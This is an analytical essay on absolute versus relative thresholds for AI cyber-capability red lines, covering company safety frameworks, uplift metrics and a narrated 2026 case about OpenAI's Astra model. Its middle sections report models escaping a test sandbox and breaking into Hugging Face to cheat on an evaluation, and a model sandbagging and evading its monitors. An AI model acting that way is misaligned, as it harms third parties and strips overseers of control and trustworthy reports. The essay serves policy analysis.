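# Absolute and relative thresholds for AI cyber capability red lines

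## Two ways to set a threshold for AI cyber capability

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use of AI, or on an ability of an AI system, that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Red lines on cyber capability concern how well a system can attack computers and networks by finding flaws in software, breaking in, moving from one machine to the next, and stealing or destroying data. Each line needs a test for when a system has crossed it, which can use either an absolute or a relative threshold. An absolute threshold is a limit on what a system can do, regardless of what anyone else can already do. A relative threshold is a limit on the difference the system makes compared with a named baseline, such as a skilled human team, the tools already in circulation or another company's model.

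The best-known campaign for red lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed it. One of the organisers' examples is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. This would cover agents that let novices trick people out of their passwords on a mass scale, that attack hardened infrastructure from start to finish on their own, or that find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) faster than defenders can patch them. Hardened systems are ones whose owners have patched and configured them to resist attack, though no agreed standard defines the term.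 The organisers offer these examples as illustrations and leave the exact wording to scientists and diplomats. The list mixes absolute and relative tests. Whether an agent can take over a power station's control system unaided is an absolute test of the agent's capability, while the zero-day test is relative because the result also depends on how fast defenders patch.

Crossing a red line would have serious consequences. The campaign's organisers envisage a binding treaty, national regulators who license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls for market-access rules that would prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that breaches the red lines. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development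 of models that reach its Critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Given these consequences, a developer, its rivals and a regulator will each have reason to interpret a vague threshold in their own favour.

Older industries define their limits in terms of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that serve as a proxy for risk and trigger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability level shows only that harm is possible and leaves out circumstances such as who is likely to attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends capability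 thresholds as a compromise in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its report on the rules its member companies have published. It argues that they are a compromise because the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, while direct estimates of risk are too uncertain to apply reliably.

### The two tests in symbols

Let P(a, T) be the probability that an actor *a*, using tools T, completes a specified attack. The specification has to include the target, its defences and the time allowed, since any of them can change the probability. Let M be the AI model under test, and let P(M) be the probability that it completes the attack with no human help beyond the opening instruction.

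An absolute threshold is a level L. The model crosses it when

P(M) ≥ L.

That threshold does not depend on what anyone else can do, so the model would have crossed it even if every criminal group in the world could already carry out the attack.

A relative threshold needs an actor, a baseline set of tools B, and a margin *d*. The model crosses it when

P(a, B + M) − P(a, B) > d.

The left-hand side is the uplift, which is how much more the actor can achieve with the model than with the baseline. Marginal risk applies the same idea to harm. It is the risk a model adds to the risk that exists without it.

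An example with invented numbers shows how the two tests can disagree. L is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2. The first attack is a break-in to a poorly maintained office network. The model alone succeeds in six attempts out of ten, so P(M) is 0.60 and the model has crossed the absolute threshold. A novice with today's tools, including a rival company's model, already succeeds with probability 0.55. Adding the new model raises that to 0.64. The uplift is 0.09, well below *d*, so the model has not crossed the relative threshold.

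In the next example, the novice, the tools and the model stay the same, but the attack requires somebody to phone the company's help desk and pose as an employee. The model has no phone access and succeeds alone with probability 0.05, far below L. The novice succeeds with probability 0.15 using the existing tools and 0.46 with guidance from the new model, an uplift of 0.31. This time the model crosses the relative threshold but stays under the absolute one.

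Both verdicts can be right because the absolute test measures how much attacking power the system has, while the relative test measures how much its arrival changes what people can do. Many writers on risk prefer the relative test for cyberattacks, which were common long before AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls a focus on marginal risk, the risk a system adds, generally sensible. It adds that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) applies marginal risk where AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks, and total risk where AI creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. In the second case, there may be no existing risk to subtract from the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*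 (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense.

That boundary is less clear than it looked in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, and there was no human attacker to serve as *a*.

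### Differences, ratios and the number of attackers

The formula above uses the difference between two probabilities, but some researchers use their ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines efficacy uplift as the expected probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability. The two measures can rank the same gains differently. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01 and a professional's from 0.4 to 0.7. The novice gains more by ratio (10 versus 1.75), but the professional gains more by difference (30 percentage points versus 0.9). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

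A threshold based only on the probability of success, even one that measures a change in that probability, can miss a large rise in harm, because P(a, T) describes one actor attempting one attack. If novices make 100,000 attempts in a year, the change from 0.001 to 0.01 means about 1,000 successful attacks instead of 100. The model may also persuade more people to try. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate expected harm from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised total risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, and that no single factor drove the increase. Most of their estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures,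 so the four-factor structure is more useful here than the estimates.

### The choice of baseline

Choosing a baseline means deciding whose ability to measure and which tools they may use. The table uses the office-network attack again, with invented numbers as before and *d* still at 0.2.

| Actor | Baseline tools B | P(a, B) | P(a, B + M) | Uplift | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Tools of 2021 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.58 | Yes |
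| Novice | Today's tools, without AI | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Novice | Today's tools and a rival model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 | No |
| Skilled team | Tools of 2021 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Skilled team | Today's tools and a rival model | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.06 | No |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. Only the comparison changes, and it decides the verdict.

The rows that use the tools of 2021 have a frozen baseline, fixed at a past date. The rows that include a rival model have a moving baseline, which is whatever is available on the day of the test. A moving baseline tends to rise, most visibly when a developer releases a capable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind of baseline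 they refer to.

A model can also be compared with skilled people working without it. The quantity is then P(M) − P(team, B), which for the office network and today's tools is 0.60 − 0.82, so the model does worse than the team. That result doesn't show how much the model would help the team or a novice, so "better than a human team" and "gives uplift to a human team" are separate tests, even though both use people as the baseline. A developer can make the same direct comparison with a competitor's model or its own previous one. Williams and colleagues list both as possible baselines, along with human performance and the state of the world at an earlier date, and Ziosi and colleagues find all four in use.

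Existing practice does not settle which approach is right. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of cyber uplift have typically compared a model's output with what people can find through an internet search. The paper acknowledges that comparing a model with other available models could be more informative about a particular release, but warns that basing policy on that comparison is a slippery slope. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

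How much a model helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as skill, money, equipment and access. A model helps most when it supplies something the actor lacked. An intelligence agency may gain little from a model that writes competent malware, because it already employs people who do that, while a small criminal group may gain a great deal. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern by skill level across their scenarios, so beginners do not necessarily gain most. CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately, each with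 and without the model.

### How testers obtain the numbers

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are hacking exercises in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a solver can attempt a whole multi-step attack. AI testers usually let the model work alone in both, so the results are evidence about P(M). In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt the same tasks with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results.

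All these results depend on elicitation, the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. If elicitation is weak, a dangerous model gets a low score. Developers have no standard elicitation method, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes their results hard to compare. It also notes that testers tell the model exactly what to look for in a CTF task, that the model may have seen published solutions in its training data, and that ranges may have no defenders. Tests can also saturate, which means models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

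Another problem with uplift trials is that leading organisations use the word "uplift" differently, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has used the term to mean help for bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied it to the improvement from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants. The paper also points out that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human abilities without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI, which leaves B undefined in the notation above.

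### What company thresholds have in common

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 and found that they cluster around two dangers. The first is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. This is a relative threshold, with a novice as the actor. The second is a system that executes an attack from end to end without human intervention, which is an absolute threshold on P(M). Several companies use both forms. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, and several mention well-defended targets.

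The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the important quantities have no values. Companies describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that none of these words has an agreed definition. The relative thresholds therefore have no set value for *d*, and each developer judges how much uplift is too much. The absolute thresholds don't clearly define the target. Several refer to systems with "state of the art" or "best practice" security, but the Forum finds little consensus on what that means, so two companies could test the same model against quite different networks and both follow their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining the risk it will tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify.

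Company thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not address how a model might help the most capable hacking groups, which the Forum notes may be able to cause the greatest harm. Companies also have not settled whether to count the combined effect of many slightly better novices or only the gain to a single attacker.

The Forum advises basing the decision on the accumulated results of several evaluations, since one test is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests checking whether a model performs particular steps, such as developing complex malware or finding a new zero-day, significantly better than other available resources. Here again, "significantly" is undefined and the baseline is unspecified. The Forum also says it remains unclear which combination of results would be enough.

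## The 2024 Beijing red line and OpenAI's Critical level as absolute thresholds

In March 2024, scientists and officials at a meeting in Beijing set an absolute threshold for cyber capability when they agreed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's safety policy also contains an absolute threshold, the Critical level, and in September 2026 the company released a model that had crossed it.

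### The Beijing statement

The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together AI researchers and policy experts from China and Western countries. Twenty-four people signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. They proposed five red lines, which cover self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception of a system's designers or regulators.

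The cyber line sets an absolute threshold: it rules out any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm, without reference to a baseline. The weapons line is relative, because it says no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and an increase has to be measured against a baseline. The signatories gave no reason for the difference. One plausible reason is that a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so a system can complete it alone, whereas a weapon needs materials and laboratories that a model can't supply. CSIS draws the same contrast to explain why cyber threats have materialised faster than biological or nuclear ones.

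In the notation used earlier, the Beijing line limits P(M) for an attack defined by its damage, regardless of the target's defences. Emptying a badly protected company's accounts would count as much as breaking into a hardened bank if the losses were serious. But the statement gives no figure for "serious" and no success rate for "able", so it doesn't set the level L. IDAIS wanted researchers to develop testable versions of the lines before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them, and it made developers responsible for showing that their systems would not cross them.

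By late 2026, OpenAI would struggle to meet that burden. In the incident it disclosed in July, its models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved between systems until they had compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running the models with reduced safeguards to test their full cyber ability, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models therefore executed a cyberattack autonomously. It is debatable whether the attack caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but the line concerns ability, and models that can take over another company's production systems could presumably do costly damage there. On an ordinary reading, at least one developer had built systems that crossed the Beijing line within 28 months of the signing.

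The Beijing wording changed in later calls. At a meeting in Venice later in 2024, the same group called on developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines. The version in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises those lines as covering systems that "enable" cyberattacks. This is broader than the Beijing wording because a system can enable an attack that a person carries out, so an ordinary coding assistant might qualify.

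The illustrative cyber ban in the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers only the uncontrolled release of dangerous agents, whereas the Beijing line forbids the ability itself. A company that kept such an agent in-house, or sold a restricted version, could therefore comply with the 2025 ban while breaching the Beijing line.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

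A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. One is that, "without human intervention", it can find zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them (attack code that takes advantage of a flaw). The other is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

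OpenAI's High level is partly comparative, since "existing bottlenecks" refers to whatever limits attackers now. The Critical level is much closer to a purely absolute threshold. The only comparative term in its definition is "novel", which depends on which attacks are already known. The framework also compares models with the tools of 2021 and with rivals' releases, but it doesn't use either comparison to define Critical cyber capability.

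Critics faulted both levels before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, called High vague and objected to its automation requirement because a model could make human attackers far more effective without automating anything. It said Critical sounded extremely high and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at that level.

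Under its framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results together with any other evidence and makes a holistic judgement, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group can therefore discount a misleading score, but an outsider with the same scores could not work out the verdict.

OpenAI's models moved quickly through this scheme. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High for cyber in February 2026. By September, models had saturated the two tests it used for the High level, and it had retired them. It was also releasing a Critical model by then.

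### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first said publicly that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was still in development and had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model on 3 September.

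OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a headline score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and has to write an exploit. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A model that runs such code in any of five attempts earns full marks for the flaw. Otherwise, it earns the fraction of the 16 signs it has shown. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

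That score is weak evidence of Critical capability, which concerns unknown flaws in complete systems. ExploitBench supplies the flaws and doesn't use a full browser. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from its training, and exploited that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still ran code of its choice far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less output. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, while Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

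The expert-led work matched the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system work, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

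OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a security company. Each challenge in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives the model a goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw or intended route in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
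|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The challenges Astra solved included zero-days in a widely deployed database system and on an up-to-date mobile device. However, the browser challenge that Irregular describes had the sandbox switched off. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

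OpenAI's Critical threshold is defined by hardened targets, but tests of Astra against such targets gave different results. OpenAI saw it break a hardened browser and operating system, while Irregular saw no success against anything fully hardened. Both can be right, because they tested different products under different conditions (Irregular's environments had no public internet access, for example), and there is no shared definition for deciding which of them used hardened targets. The UK's AI Security Institute has since reported that Astra compromised a hardened simulated network, which supports OpenAI's verdict but doesn't settle what "hardened" means.

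OpenAI's public explanation of the designation is also less strict than the threshold. The company wrote that Astra can exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" with no person "guiding each step". The framework requires "critical" systems, exploits of "all severity levels" and no human intervention. Asking Astra to adapt its browser attack was a human intervention, though a small one. The evidence strongly suggests that Astra can do what worried OpenAI when it wrote the framework, but doesn't show that Astra meets every condition of the threshold as written.

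These tests are better at proving that a model has crossed an absolute threshold than at proving that it hasn't. One working exploit chain shows that the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers used too little computing power or the wrong tools. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound for this reason. It also found that Astra could underperform on a test when instructed to, without its monitors noticing. It was therefore sensible to apply the threshold in August on the basis of "cannot rule out", before the proof was complete.

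### The prescribed halt and what OpenAI did

For a Critical cyber model, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's actual pauses were more selective. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. From 7 August, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Training and evaluations that met them continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 28 August, four days before the designation, the company restarted a large paused training run.

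OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The measures also restricted what customers could do. In one evaluation, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with the standard safeguards, compared with 92% for approved users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* pointed out that the restrictions affect defenders too, because agencies and businesses outside the programme lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses.

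On a narrow reading, OpenAI complied with the rule, because the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it had new ones in place by the time it designated the model. But some of Astra's training continued throughout August, which violates a plain reading of "halt further development". Outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI complied, because the 2025 framework left the Critical standard to be written later. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It did not do so, and the designation on 1 September still linked to the April 2025 update.

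OpenAI has been slow to replace its Preparedness Framework. It was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European law, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

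### How well absolute thresholds hold up

Clarity is one of two advantages that supporters of absolute thresholds can point to, but the Astra case supports it less well than the other. OpenAI needed more than three weeks, several new tests and a holistic judgement to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and its outside tester's use of the word "hardened" suggested the opposite answer.

The stronger claim for absolute thresholds is that they resist dilution. Suppose a rival had released an equally capable model on 15 August. Measured against a baseline that included that rival, Astra would have shown almost no uplift and would not have crossed a relative threshold. Its exploits against the browser and the operating system would have been the same, so the Critical designation would have stood. Comparisons are still useful for deciding what to do next. When OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards,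 it considered whether the model would reduce the expertise, time or cost needed to cause three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. The company asked these questions about uplift after an absolute test had established that strong safeguards were necessary.

One objection to an absolute scale is that it cannot distinguish between models above its highest threshold. Critical is OpenAI's top level, so the framework has no way to record that a later model is ten times more dangerous than Astra. The same limit applies to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI launched on 5 November. OpenAI could add levels, and there is room for them, since Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. But someone would have to define each new level before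 a model reached it, and OpenAI did not update its framework in time for Astra.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a different kind of scale. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Such a scale has no top level for AI systems to exceed, but its thresholds are relative, so using it would require deciding which people to compare the system with and whether they may use AI themselves.

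The words in an absolute threshold also change meaning as defences improve. For example, a model might break six out of ten hardened products this year. If the makers fix those flaws and use the same model to find and fix others, it might break only one in ten a year later. P(M) would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 without any change in the model, because "hardened" would now describe stronger products. "Novel" shifts as well, since an attack strategy stops being novel once other people have seen it. "Many" has no number attached.

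A regulator could fix the threshold's meaning by naming particular products, versions and settings as of a given date. That would make the test repeatable, but ExploitBench shows that once flaws become public, descriptions of them enter the training data and high scores start to reflect memory. Refreshing the targets under fixed rules, as OpenAI did with its 20 recent flaws, avoids most of this problem but introduces some drift.

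The drift is less worrying than it first appears, because an absolute threshold that follows the state of defence can become easier to stay under as defences improve. A model's score against hardened targets then falls, and the world is safer from that model. By contrast, when a rival releases a dangerous model, the world becomes more dangerous but the next model's uplift falls, so that model can more easily stay under a relative threshold that counts rivals' models.

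The hardest objection concerns what happens after a system crosses the line. Somebody must then enforce the line, redraw it or drop it. Nobody had the authority to enforce the Beijing line, which depended on national regulators and an international audit that the signatories could only recommend. OpenAI had the authority to enforce its own rule, and it released Astra two days after the designation. In practice the Critical level triggered safeguards rather than prohibiting release, so it was weaker than a red line.

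That outcome is reasonably defensible because the trigger changed OpenAI's behaviour, delaying training, restricting customers and adding substantial monitoring costs, while a total ban would have denied defenders a tool that found and reported serious flaws. The weakness is that OpenAI judged both whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, while also reporting that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in adversarial tests. The 2025 framework described the Critical capability in two detailed conditions but did not specify the safeguards that would end a halt. OpenAI had to decide on them when a finished model was waiting for release and every extra requirement meant a longer delay.

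## Company rules that compare a model with existing tools and rival models

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber involves almost no comparison with existing tools or rival models, but several other company thresholds depend on such comparisons. OpenAI also considers rival models when it decides how strong a dangerous model's safeguards must be. A competitor's release can therefore keep a new model below a threshold, or weaken the safeguards a developer requires once a model has crossed one.

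### Baselines in company thresholds

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds that depend on how much a model adds to what people could otherwise do. The table lists the baselines in their policies, including Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Threshold | Baseline | Effect on the result if a rival releases a similar model |
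|---|---|---|
| Amazon, cyber | Other publicly available research or tools | Uplift falls |
| Microsoft, cyber | Not stated in the threshold | Depends on the assessor |
| Google, cyber | A world without generative AI | None |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | OpenAI's own researchers as of 2024 | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | None |

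Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" beyond what is publicly available. Amazon sets no date for that comparison, so the baseline includes a rival's open-weight model from the day it is released. In the office-network example, adding a rival model to a novice's tools cut the new model's uplift from 0.52 to 0.09. A model could therefore cross Amazon's threshold in March, while an identical one stayed under it in April because a rival had released a model in between. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If "uniquely" is read literally, no model could meet that test once a rival offered the same help.

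Microsoft's threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" without naming a baseline. In the same example, an assessor would get 0.09 using Amazon's baseline and 0.52 using Google's.

A model reaches Google's cyber level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In a footnote, Google defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Rival models therefore can't make the threshold harder to reach, although improvements in ordinary hacking tools can. Google does not specify whether testers should include hacking tools with AI-written code in this baseline, which is a practical problem because programmers now use AI to write a lot of software.

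OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to choose which dangers to track. One of its five criteria for a tracked category is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not currently be caused at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example of existing tools, and says Meta's framework helped inform the criteria. The net-new test applies to a whole field, such as cybersecurity, so a rival's release does not affect it.

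OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry also uses 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches that level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. Assuming unlimited access makes the baseline stronger, because a model can't reach the level merely by saving a novice the price of a database subscription.

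Anthropic uses a later date, so its baseline includes some AI. Its threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons covers systems that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and has no baseline date.

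### Why biology has a date and cyber does not

OpenAI uses a frozen baseline for biology and an absolute Critical level for cyber, probably for the same reason as the split in the Beijing statement: a model can complete a cyberattack alone, but a weapon needs laboratory work. In biology the model mostly assists a person, and measuring assistance requires a baseline. OpenAI drops the baseline when no human is involved. One route to its Critical level for biology is a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a threat "without human intervention".

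Freezing the baseline date would also distort uplift measurements in cyber, because old attack tools stop working. Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 had a 0.20 chance of breaking into a fully updated network that year. Software makers have since fixed the flaws those tools exploit, so by 2026 the same novice with the same tools has a 0.02 chance. A new model raises it to 0.25. The measured uplift over the frozen baseline is 0.23, but it would be only 0.05 if the old tools still worked as well as they did in 2021. Testers could freeze the target as well, but they would then measure how well the model attacks obsolete software.

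Unlike software, known pathogens don't get patched, so the tools of 2021 remain a fairly stable point of comparison. Google draws a similar contrast when it explains how securely developers should store dangerous models. It says defences against some biological and other mass-casualty threats are hard to build, whereas it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the cyber damage from a stolen model.

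In any field, a frozen baseline shares a weakness with absolute thresholds. Once most new models comfortably beat the tools of 2021, the baseline no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI addresses this in biology with a Critical level above High, for models that help experts create novel threats or that do the work themselves.

### How rivals affect the choice of safeguards

OpenAI's framework includes a marginal-risk clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field, on three conditions:

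- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

The clause doesn't change a model's classification. A Critical model stays Critical, but OpenAI can release it with less protection than before.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. The three conditions do not appear in that part of the framework. On a permissive reading, the group could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's are weaker still, and OpenAI would never have to announce an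 adjustment. OpenAI may well intend the clause containing those conditions to govern all such cases, but it should say so.

OpenAI publicly justified releasing Astra by pointing to the model's own safeguards rather than the marginal-risk clause. Its evidence included cyber tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Two days before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

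Google's version has fewer limits. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Its more detailed example describes a rival whose safeguards are less effective than Google's own, which resembles OpenAI's third condition. But Google gives this only as an example of something to consider, and it does not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's or to announce that it has relied on the comparison.

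Google applies similar reasoning to the theft of model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. It recommends a minimum level of security for models that reach its cyber threshold, but it may accept weaker security if that matches how other developers protect similar models. A rival's release can therefore affect how Google responds once a model reaches the threshold, but not whether the model has reached it.

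### Two developers that compare themselves with each other

A hypothetical case shows how these rules can interact. Developers A and B have equally capable models, and attackers make 100 serious attempts a year. B's safeguards block 95% of attempts. A then releases its model with safeguards that block only 60%. If attackers can move freely between models, they all switch to A's, and 40 attempts succeed instead of 5.

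Let *s*(A) and *s*(B) be the shares of attempts that each developer blocks. The number of successful attempts is

100 × (1 − min(*s*(A), *s*(B))).

B's marginal risk is the difference between this number and the number that would succeed if only A's model existed:

100 × max(0, *s*(A) − *s*(B)).

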